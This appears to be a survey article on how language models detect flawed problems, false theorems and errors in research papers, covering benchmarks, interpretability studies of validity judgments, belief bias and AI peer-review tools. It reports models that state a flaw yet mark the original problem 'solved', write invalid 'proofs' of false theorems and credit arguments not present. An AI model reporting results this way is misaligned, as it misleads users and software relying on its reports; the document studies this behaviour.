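GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems. Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, Fable 5.1 rejected 27 and Opus 5 rejected 23, but Opus 4.8 rejected only seven, Sonnet 5 only three and Haiku 4.5 only two. The models rarely rejected valid problems, except for the open model gpt-oss-120b. It rejected 14 valid problems and only ten flawed ones, always because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other models named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

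Problem-solving ability doesn't fully explain these differences. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the flawed problems while Opus 4.8 rejected only 7.

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed 12 of their 90 flawed problems, although all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model then answered a corrected problem and reported the original as solved. An engineer who reads the whole reply will see the warning, but software that reads only the status will pass the numbers on. In five of the 11, the correction appears only in the prose, outside the structured part that a program would normally read.

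This pattern may be less general than it sounds. Eight of the 12 misses involve the beam and its gauge, where ignoring one faulty instrument is an obvious way to work around the flaw. On 20 simpler pairs, the same three models missed 23 flaws and stated only 11 of them. AI raters decided which replies stated a flaw, and no human checked their decisions.

Yang and Wang then retested four Claude models and changed the form of the reply. One version of the form replaced "cannot solve" with the status "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Sonnet 5 completed only 16 pairs with both forms.

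| Model | Flawed rejected, "cannot solve" form | Flawed rejected, "flawed" form | Valid solved, "cannot solve" form | Valid solved, "flawed" form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The new form nearly eliminated missed flaws, but three of the models solved fewer valid problems with it. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each raised two false alarms, up from none with the old form. Asking for the type of defect strongly hints that there may be one, so better reporting is probably only part of the improvement.

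Opus 5 rejected 12 flawed problems with the old form, although it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three runs shortly before. Yang and Wang can't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or the model's results vary that much between runs. Either way, a single run is a poor basis for ranking models on this task.

### Calculating a limit and rejecting a load above it

A model might accept an impossible problem because it can't calculate precisely enough to see that it is impossible. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tests this with steel beams, which collapse above a certain load, and spinning disks, which burst above a certain speed. Each problem sets the load or speed a known percentage above or below the limit. In separate questions, models had to calculate only the limit. The valid items came from the same generator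 as the flawed ones but were drawn independently, so they aren't valid twins in the strict sense.

| Model | Flawed beams rejected (of 20) | Flawed disks rejected (of 18) | Valid items solved (of 38) | False alarms (of 38) | Limits calculated precisely (of 10) | No answer (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 38 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 | 38 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
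| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 18 | 37 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 19 | 17 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 17 | 33 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 38 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 12 | 31 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 6 | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 34 | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 38 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 38 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
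| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 36 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Opus 5 solved every valid item and calculated every limit precisely, but it rejected only one flawed beam in 20. Imprecise calculation can't explain these misses, because the beams it accepted had loads 10% to 30% above the limit, while even the least precise model's typical error on the limit questions was about 0.014%.

Some of the other low scores have different causes. Gemini 4 Argon accepted only two flawed beams but gave no answer for 15, mostly because it hit the 45-minute time limit. Four of the five beams Fable 5.1 missed were within 1% of the design limit, so a reader who treats the printed numbers as rounded could reasonably call those designs possible. GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 flawed beams, but this is weak evidence that it detected the flaws, because it also rejected many valid items.

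Yang and Wang then generated 80 new designs, half of them impossible, and stated the assumptions that the first set had left open. One version of the prompt asked only whether the beam could carry the load or the disk could reach the speed. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which received only the beams, rejected all 20 impossible ones. Neither model rejected a design that was possible.

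When asked for the full set of answers, Opus 5 accepted 21 of the same 40 designs, even though the prompt told it to decline if any requested quantity had no valid value. In ten of those 21 replies, it wrote that the design exceeded the limit, and in five more it gave a limit below the stated load or speed without comparing the two. Gemini accepted six of its 20 impossible beams and gave no answer for another six. Like gpt-oss-120b with the Olympiad proofs, these models could make the judgment but often didn't apply it under the ordinary prompt.

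### Proofs of false theorems

In mathematics, the impossible task is often to prove something false. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) turned 504 competition problems from 2025 into plausible false theorems. For example, one problem was to find all functions of a certain kind, and the false version was to prove that a nonzero one exists. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed the changes. GPT-5 gave invalid proofs for 29.0% of the false theorems, the lowest rate among ten models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate, at 70.2%.

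*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a harder version of the test, which uses statements from the abstracts of new research papers. A model alters each statement so that it must be false if the paper is right, for example by reversing an implication. A tested model succeeds if it identifies the altered statement as false or reports that it can't prove it. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.7% of the statements, GPT-5.4 on 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 4.5%.

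Opus 4.6 also answered 58.0% of a set of research questions correctly, so weak mathematical ability alone is unlikely to explain its 4.5% on BrokenArXiv. But BrokenArXiv, like the fallacy dataset LOGIC, contains only flawed items, so scores on it don't measure how well models tell true statements from false ones.

### Why models answer anyway

One explanation is that developers train reasoning models by rewarding them for solving problems, nearly all of which have solutions. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) argue in *Euston* that models trained this way keep producing answers even when the problem is false. If they are right, models should answer flawed problems whether or not there is a user to please, and should object more often when objecting is rewarded.

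Yang and Wang tried a prompt that gave one point for a correct answer, took away nine for a wrong one and gave zero for "cannot solve". With this prompt, Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 flawed disk problems, up from five, and Opus 5 also rejected all 18, up from nine. Neither model rejected a valid disk problem. But Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 valid beam problems under the same prompt. The result fits the training explanation, but the prompt also reminds the model that it may decline to answer.

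Cheng and colleagues trained a small model, with eight billion parameters, by rewarding it for correctly labelling statements from 3,026 pairs, each with a true statement and a corrupted version. Before this training, the model rejected about 38% of both true and false statements in a held-out test, and often ran out of space before giving a verdict. Afterwards it rejected 79% of the false statements and 51.5% of the true ones. The training helped it tell them apart to some extent, but also made it much more likely to reject statements of either kind.

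When the model was asked to prove false statements from BrokenArXiv, its success rate rose only from 14.6% to 19.5%, which could be chance. Training a model to judge statements on request may therefore do little when nobody asks for a judgment. A direct test of the training explanation would compare two models that differ only in whether their training included unsolvable problems and rewarded them for saying that those problems were unsolvable.

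Another common explanation is deference to the user, which researchers often call sycophancy. If this is the cause, models should be more critical of claims that don't come from the user. Petrov and colleagues tested this with a staged conversation in which the false theorem appeared to be the model's own suggestion. The models "proved" false theorems up to 15.6% more often. So the claim doesn't have to come from the user, but the models may still have been deferring to the user's request for a proof.

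Difficulty can also affect how often a model "proves" a false theorem. On the proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it couldn't. Deference doesn't predict that gap, so some of what looks like deference is probably a failure to see that the theorem is false. For gpt-oss-120b, however, the two rates were almost the same, at 42.4% and 43.2%.

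Models may also be reading the question charitably, as people do when they assume that a problem contains a misprint. If so, they should work around a flaw mainly when there is an obvious correction. The gauge that accounts for eight of the 12 misses in the first engineering study fits this pattern well. Some of the beam replies in the second study also fit, because the models assumed a stronger beam section at the middle support only when this made the problem solvable.

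Charitable interpretation is a weaker explanation for the other beam replies. When Yang and Wang reworded the original beam problems to rule out the stronger section, Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20 flawed ones. In 13 of those replies, it stated that the load was impossible but still reported "solved".

They also tested a more specific version of the idea. Three of the four quantities requested for each beam stay valid above the collapse load, so a model might choose "solved" to avoid discarding three valid answers. If so, Opus 5 should reject fewer flawed beams when more of the answers are valid. Instead, it rejected more: 18 of 20 when three were valid, compared with 14 of 20 when none were.

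A charitable reader would normally mention the correction, and models differ in whether they do. In MMPCBench, the largest Qwen3-VL model openly corrected 37% of the flawed questions and answered the corrected versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead asked the user what was meant for 23% of them. DeepSeek-R1's answer about the yarn neither mentioned a correction nor asked what the user meant.

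## What models compute when they judge an argument

A model can have the ability a check needs and not use it, as Opus 5 showed with the overloaded beams. Researchers have looked for the reason in models' internal computations, mostly in small models judging very simple arguments.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or a digit. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called a state, which passes through a stack of layers that each change it a little. Within a layer, parts called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model picks the next token. An early layer can't use a result that a later layer computes unless the model writes that result down as text, which then passes through the layers from the first one.

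Researchers study a model's internal states with two main tools. A probe is a small program trained to predict something, such as a correct sum, from the states in one layer. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information, though the model may not be using it. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two texts and copy part of its state from one run into the other. If the output changes, that part of the state affects the output.

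### Jane's sixteen apples

Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. Here are two bad solutions:

- 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples.
- 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples.

Small models tend to reject the solution that ends in 13 and accept the one that ends in 16, although the same sum is wrong in both. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *The Validation Gap*. They had four models judge thousands of such solutions without writing out any reasoning first. The table shows the percentage of pairs that a model got right, meaning it rejected the flawed solution and accepted the correct version.

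| Model | Only the sum is wrong (16, then 13) | Same wrong number twice (16, then 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5 | 41.0 |

Judging each solution by coin toss would get 25% of the pairs right. Three models did worse than that on the repeated error, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B did so because it mostly accepted both solutions in a pair. All four models gave the correct sum every time when they had to complete it themselves, so poor arithmetic isn't the cause.

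Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues used a fast approximation of patching to find the connections that matter for the verdict. Less than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce a model's verdicts on each type of solution. Many of these lie in the middle layers, at the token where the final answer appears. They include attention heads that link the digits of the sum to matching digits in the final answer, which the researchers call consistency heads. When the text has 16 and then 13, one such head links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. When the text has 16 twice, the head links both pairs of digits, as it does in a correct solution with 13 twice. These heads can detect that two numbers differ, but not that both are wrong.

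To test whether these heads control the verdict, the researchers copied the attention patterns of six of them from solutions with mismatched numbers into solutions with the repeated error. Qwen-2.5-1.5B then caught many more of the errors. The experiment shows that the heads can change the verdict, but not how much they usually contribute to it, because the copied patterns were about three times their normal strength.

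The good scores in the first column may therefore also reflect shallow checks. A model that correctly rejects "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples" may do so only because 16 and 13 differ, which is a shallow check by the definition used here.

The models can add, but probes suggest that they compute the sum too late to compare it with the 16. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, a probe could read the correct sum only from the higher layers, whereas the consistency heads are in the middle ones. The other models show a similar order, with some variation. Phi-3-Mini's middle layers already contain some information about the sum, which may be why it caught the most repeated errors. But the same is true to some extent of Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, which caught the fewest.

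The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment that repaired the check. The researchers took Qwen-2.5-1.5B's state from layer 22 at the first digit of the wrong sum and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. At the first digit, the model is preparing to produce the second, so this state probably contains the 3 of the correct 13. Adding it raised accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 points and hardly lowered accuracy on single errors. The repair only moved information the model had already computed to a point where the check could use it. Similar repairs worked well for two of the other models, though Llama-3.2-3B gained much less.

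### How far the apples generalise

These findings come from four small models tested on sums of two single-digit numbers. An even more important limitation is that the models gave their verdicts immediately, whereas a model that writes "5 + 8 = 13" before judging makes the correct sum available to every layer. Reasoning models already do well on the arithmetic in BIG-Bench Mistake, so today's strongest checkers probably wouldn't accept 16 as the number of Jane's apples.

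Explanations of this type can also miss the causes of a model's errors, even when they account for its successes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits, which are small sets of connections that are supposed to account for a model's behaviour on a task. One task was to choose the next name in sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to". Four circuits for GPT-2 small, an old model, matched its answers on at least 97.3% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues found their circuits using solutions that the models had judged correctly, so those circuits may have the same weakness. Their copying experiments are less open to this objection, because they changed the models' verdicts on solutions the models had misjudged.

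Other studies have found useful information inside models that does not reach the output. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, had Gemma 2 2B add three-digit numbers. Probes on its late layers read the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy, on a set in which half of the model's own answers were wrong. Probes could read the two numbers to be added from an early layer but couldn't predict the sum until much later, which suggests that the model had done at least part of the addition, rather than the probes doing it all. When the researchers used probes to choose which steps the model should redo, the model corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without spoiling any correct ones.

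In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a model checks its own work. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to combine given numbers into a target, for example 20, 14 and 40 into 28, and to write after each attempt whether it had worked. They found 33 attention heads that attend to the target when the model reaches it, and disabling as few as three stopped the model from recognising a correct result. They found similar components in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Comparing the result with the target is the right way to tell whether an attempt reached 28, but it presumably wouldn't reveal errors in the arithmetic. Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

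### Reasoning models that check the answer

A reasoning model that solves the problem itself and compares answers will catch a wrong answer such as Jane's 16 apples, but not a bad argument for the right number. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* by planting flaws in correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems while leaving the right answer in place. They shuffled or removed steps, replaced the reasoning with a circular argument, or deleted from the problem a premise that the solution still used. Models graded each solution from 0 to 3, following instructions with examples of how such flaws should lower the grade. A flaw counted as caught if the grade was below 3.

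Nine reasoning models, from o1 to GPT-6 Astra, solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They accepted at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. But of the flawed solutions with right answers, o1 caught only 25.2%, GPT-5 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83.4%. Most models detected circular reasoning, but all did poorly at detecting missing steps.

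The researchers gave similar tasks to 195 people, who solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers. The gap between these two rates was much smaller than it was for most of the models. But the people worked only on primary-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones and did worse on them. People also marked down about 17% of the sound solutions.

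In one example, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The planted solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting the student with an equation that the solution doesn't contain. This is another case of silent repair, though not a clear one. Among the jargon, the solution does mention that 20 and its double add up to 60, and a generous teacher might accept that as a check.

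Sun, Yeo and colleagues tested whether the right answer itself was swaying four open models, including one with 235 billion parameters. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and made a copy of each with the answer increased by one. Then they ran the model on the original text but replaced its internal states at the answer with those from the altered copy. This reversed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Replacing the states in a single layer still reversed 14% to 47%.

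These results show that the answer affects the verdict even in models much larger than those in the apples study. But any good grader should reject a solution when its answer becomes wrong, so a reversed verdict doesn't prove that the model detected the original flaw. It is more telling that the model had previously accepted the solution despite its flawed reasoning.

The researchers also trained probes to predict from a model's states whether the reasoning was valid. In gpt-oss-20b, the best probe was 89% accurate on solutions that the model had judged correctly, but did worse than chance on flawed solutions that it had accepted. Sun, Yeo and colleagues conclude that the right answer can corrupt the model's representation of validity. A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the validity of the reasoning, because its training examples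 included only correct verdicts. It would then fail on the flawed solutions that the model had accepted. Another probe, trained with those solutions included, avoided this problem but still did little better than chance on them. This suggests that the model's states did not represent the flaw by the time it finished reading, at least in a form that a simple probe can detect.

Reasoning models seem to carry information about whether their own answers are right. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that probes could often predict this from the internal states of reasoning models with up to 70 billion parameters. The signal was much weaker in a comparable model without training in long reasoning. In one eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, probes trained on mathematics scored only 0.56 to 0.63 on logic puzzles, on a scale where 0.5 is chance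 and 1 is perfect. So these probes may detect signs of success in a familiar subject more than correctness in general. They also predict only whether an answer is right, which is little help in finding a bad step in the reasoning.

### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

A model's beliefs about the world can also distort its verdict on an argument. A syllogism is an argument with two premises about categories. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, use examples like these:

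- All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats.
- No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines.

The argument that some dogs are cats is valid, given that canines exist, because its premises imply that any canine is both a dog and a cat. It is unsound because its first premise is false. The argument that some dogs are canines has true premises and a true conclusion, but it is invalid, because the same reasoning with "parrots" in place of "canines" would show that some dogs are parrots.

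People often judge such arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 for this bias, using 1,280 syllogisms about familiar categories such as dogs, pines and warships. Their measure averages how much more often a model accepts valid arguments when the conclusion is believable and how much more often it rejects invalid arguments when the conclusion is unbelievable. A model would score 0 if it ignored belief and 100 if it judged only by belief. The table gives percentages for three of the models, with and without written reasoning.

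| Model | Valid accepted: believable / unbelievable | Invalid rejected: believable / unbelievable | Belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | 100 / 60.9 | 67.5 / 98.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | 98.7 / 93.1 | 86.7 / 100 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | 97.3 / 60.9 | 90.8 / 97.1 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, written reasoning | 98.7 / 97.7 | 97.5 / 100 | 1.7 |
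| Qwen3-32B, immediate answer | 96.0 / 89.7 | 85.8 / 92.2 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, written reasoning | 98.7 / 87.4 | 97.5 / 99.0 | 6.4 |

All ten models showed the bias when they answered immediately, with scores from 6.3 to 41.8. Written reasoning lowered the score for nearly all of them, to at most 14.7. The Qwen3 models, which are trained for long reasoning, generally did well when they reasoned in writing, but so did two of the three Gemma 3 models, which lack that training. Qwen3-32B had little bias to begin with, and reasoning did not reduce it.

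Reasoning in writing doesn't always make a model's verdicts less biased. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to reason step by step often reached the same biased verdicts as when they answered directly, and justified them with reasoning that looked logical. The models had to finish within 512 tokens, which left little room for a careful check.

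### Two directions that nearly coincide

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi then looked for the bias in the models' states. They averaged a model's states just before it answered "valid" and subtracted the average of its states just before it answered "invalid". The difference is a direction in the space of states from "invalid" to "valid". They found another direction, from "false" to "true", by having the model judge single statements such as "some dogs are cats".

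The directions for validity and truth were similar. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, their cosine similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For comparison, the models also made two other kinds of yes-or-no judgment, about harmful requests and about which of two categories is broader. The similarity between the directions for those judgments and the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13. Moving a model's state along the truth direction could also reverse its verdict on validity. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where this kind of change reversed more than three quarters of the judgments.

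Models seem to represent validity and truth in overlapping ways. The comparison judgments make it unlikely that the overlap comes merely from both tasks having two possible answers. It could still come partly from the answers themselves, because the researchers recorded the model's internal states just before it replied, and "valid" is closer in meaning to "true" than to "harmless".

The overlap can't fully explain the bias either. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, bias tended to be greater when the directions were more similar, but written reasoning greatly reduced the bias without making the directions less similar. The study doesn't identify what else changes when a model reasons in writing. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an earlier study that points to a different part of the mechanism, a circuit for syllogisms that additional attention heads can contaminate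 with beliefs about the world.

Reducing the bias also doesn't necessarily improve a model's logic. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi built a correction from the difference between the model's average states on the two tasks and added it to one layer of Qwen2.5-32B. The bias fell from 34.8 to 7.2, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on whether the conclusion was believable.

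Nobody knows why the directions overlap. The researchers suggest that most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises, so models have few examples from which to learn the difference between validity and truth. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models, some on text with many valid arguments from false premises and others on text with few.

Reasoning models may also have the opposite tendency. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) tested models on items for which formal logic and everyday interpretation give different answers. For example, most people take "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $5" to mean that there will be no $5 without mowing, although this doesn't follow formally. Reasoning models favoured the formal answer, while other models favoured the everyday one. Strict formality helps with the dogs and canines but can misinterpret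 ordinary promises. It may also contribute to the false alarms that reasoning models raised on everyday arguments in SmartyPat-Bench, though nobody has tested the connection.

### From small arguments to real ones

Each of these mechanisms would miss a different kind of bad argument. A checker that only compares the lines of a proof with each other could pass the slip proof, because the wrong 1/4 in one line matches the 1/4 in the next. A checker that starts from the conclusion may reject both the slip proof and the missing-case proof, but it would do worst on a bad proof of a true theorem, because its own knowledge would support the conclusion.

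Checking the answer may explain why models miss some errors in ProcessBench, but it explains less about Hard2Verify, where most problems are open-ended. There, the model's belief that the theorem is true might have a similar effect. However, none of these studies measured belief bias in long proofs, and results from two-premise syllogisms may not apply to Olympiad solutions.

There is no comparable account of what happens inside a model when an argument omits something, so the evidence comes only from how models respond. Madiraju gave four small models word problems with an added premise that the original didn't support. The models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to object if they could use the premise in a calculation, such as a price, than if it was useless, such as a birthplace. Accepting a price that the user supplies is often reasonable, but the result fits the engineering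 problems, where models often carried on as long as they had numbers to work with.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for right answers during training teaches them to look for the right answer when they grade. This is plausible but unproven, because they didn't compare models trained in different ways. Such training probably doesn't fully explain the models' trouble with missing steps, since the people in the study, who had no such training, also did little better than chance on them.

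## Errors in research papers and research-level proofs

Most of the arguments in the tests so far fit on a page or two. A research paper can be fifty pages long, and a sentence on page 3 may contradict an assumption in an appendix. The length also makes it hard to score a checker. Experts can label every step of a competition solution, but nobody knows how many flaws a published paper contains. Some researchers therefore plant errors in papers, so they know at least some of what a checker should find. Others run a checker on real papers and verify what it flags, which shows how often its objections are right but not how many flaws it missed.

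### One hundred planted errors

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors cover 62 categories, from wrong statistics to conclusions that go beyond the people studied. Models caught his first set of errors at once, so he made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it. He removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis (a study combining the results of earlier ones) requires from one paper, and the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure from another.

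General-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then reviewed the altered papers, as did two commercial review services, Refine and Reviewer3. A judge model decided whether any comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

| System | Run in 2026 | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
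| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | June | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | March | 60 | 421 | $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 59 | 310 | $0.25 |
| Refine | June | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | March | 56 | 278 | $0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | June | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | March | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
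| Reviewer3 | June | 30 | 125 | subscription |

With only 100 errors, a difference of a few between two systems means little. For instance, the table doesn't clearly show that reasoning helps, since GPT-5.5 caught five more errors with it and GPT-5.4 caught four fewer. The overall detection rate may be typical, though. Litvak mentions that Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, and that the group's best system found 71.6% of them.

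Combining different systems caught many more errors than using one alone. The general-purpose models together caught 91 of the errors, and adding the two commercial services raised the total to 93. Refine caught more of the errors that the best single model missed than any other system did, although it ranked only sixth on its own and cost over 150 times as much per paper as GPT-5.5.

Running the same model again, however, found no new errors. If GPT-5.5 missed errors at random, three runs together would have found about 98 of the 100. Its misses must therefore be largely systematic, at least at the one temperature setting Litvak tried (temperature controls how much a model's output varies). Naik and colleagues found much the same with Olympiad proofs, where twelve different prompts worked better than twelve runs of the best prompt.

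All eleven systems in the table also missed the same seven of the 100 errors, all of them omissions. If the systems had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them. For one of the seven, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements about preregistration, which means publishing the plan of a study before carrying it out, and its assurance that every measure, manipulation and exclusion had been reported. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

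It is debatable whether the systems should have objected to the altered paper. It looks exactly like one by honest authors who never preregistered anything, and a checker that objected to every such paper would object to a large part of the literature. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would at least ask about preregistration. He writes that all the systems struggled with omissions, but he doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so the share of omissions they caught is unknown.

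### The comments nobody could score

GPT-5.5 with high reasoning made 512 comments and caught 71 planted errors. Most of the remaining comments must be about something other than the planted errors. Litvak couldn't tell whether they were right, because the ten papers had faults of their own before he edited them and nobody had assessed those. A comment that matches no planted error may be a false alarm or may point out a real flaw that the original reviewers missed.

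The test therefore measures a catch rate but no pass rate, which favours harsh checkers. Systems that made more comments tended to catch more errors. GPT-5.5 without reasoning made about 70 comments per paper, and a reviewer who makes that many will catch some planted errors partly because they comment on so much of the paper. Pooling has the same problem on a larger scale, because it also applies the single-flag rule. The eleven systems in the table made 3,641 comments on ten papers. Many are surely duplicates, but an editor would still have to search through them to find the 93 errors.

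Running the systems on the unaltered papers as well would help, because a comment that appears both before and after an edit can't be a response to it. Experts would still have to judge the comments one by one to determine which are right.

### Contradictions and their distance from the main claim

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted only contradictions, using 257 papers from five AI conferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro first mapped each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods. The pipeline then produced 1,164 altered papers, each with one passage replaced by a version that contradicts the original paper.

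The benchmark sorts contradictions by distance, which is the number of links between the altered statement and the nearest main claim. At distance 0, the altered statement is itself a main claim, such as that a new method needs less memory than the old one. At distance 5, it might be a setting in a minor experiment. Distance measures the altered statement's importance, not its position in the text, so the results can't show whether checkers have more trouble when two conflicting statements are far apart on the page or in the paper.

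Teo and colleagues compared three existing review systems with their own, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4. Their system reads the main text three times, first to outline it, then to take detailed notes and look for weaknesses, and finally to write the review. Each system produced several reviews of every paper, and the researchers counted a contradiction as caught if at least one review identified it. Their system caught over 70% of contradictions at distance 0, about four times as many as the next best. For every system, the catch rate fell as the distance grew, except at distance 6, where there were only 18 papers.

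The researchers take this decline as a sign that their measure of severity works. It may also reflect how people write papers and reviews. Authors repeat a main claim in the abstract, the introduction and the conclusion, so a reversed version contradicts several other passages, while a minor setting may appear only twice. Since a review normally lists the most important weaknesses, a system could also notice that two settings disagree but not mention it.

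Some of the new system's lead comes from the model it runs on. The three older systems used OpenAI models, and one of them did considerably better when Teo and colleagues switched it to Claude Sonnet 4. But they also stopped it from cutting off the end of long papers, which let it look for contradictions in pages it hadn't received before, so the new model doesn't account for all of the improvement. Their own system reads at most ten pages of main text closely, because they noticed during development that a model's understanding gets worse as the input gets longer.

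### Papers withdrawn for real errors

Teo and colleagues doubt that their contradictions resemble genuine mistakes. People who read 50 of them found that 34% didn't fit the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. A
passage that doesn't fit gives a checker something to notice besides the contradiction, so the benchmark is probably easier than finding genuine mistakes.

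The researchers also tested their system on natural errors, using papers whose authors had withdrawn them and stated why. It found the stated error in only 16% of these papers, or 26% when the judge model also accepted a similar concern. The other three systems scored 2% to 9% on the stricter standard and 5% to 18% on the looser one. Planted contradictions may be easier to find, but the subject also changed. Most of the withdrawn papers are in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning papers.

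One case that counted only under the looser standard shows how difficult the scoring is. An author had withdrawn a paper because of "a flaw in Lemma 9". The system's review described the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 as "not convincingly established" and singled out the intricate algorithm in Lemma 9. Teo and colleagues consider this a correct objection. It points to the right lemma but doesn't identify an error there, and a reviewer who distrusts every intricate lemma would have written the same thing. By the definitions used here, the check located the flaw but wasn't deep. The withdrawal note is too vague for us to tell whether the system understood more than it wrote.

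### Searching published mathematics for counterexamples

Other researchers have checked papers with no known errors. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker using GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers (*To Err Is Human*, 2025). In mathematics, the largest recent survey covers 793 papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post work before referees have approved it. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes the survey in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

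Gehrunger and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of each paper and search for explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and graded how serious it was.

| Grade | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge: fails as written, but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
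| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

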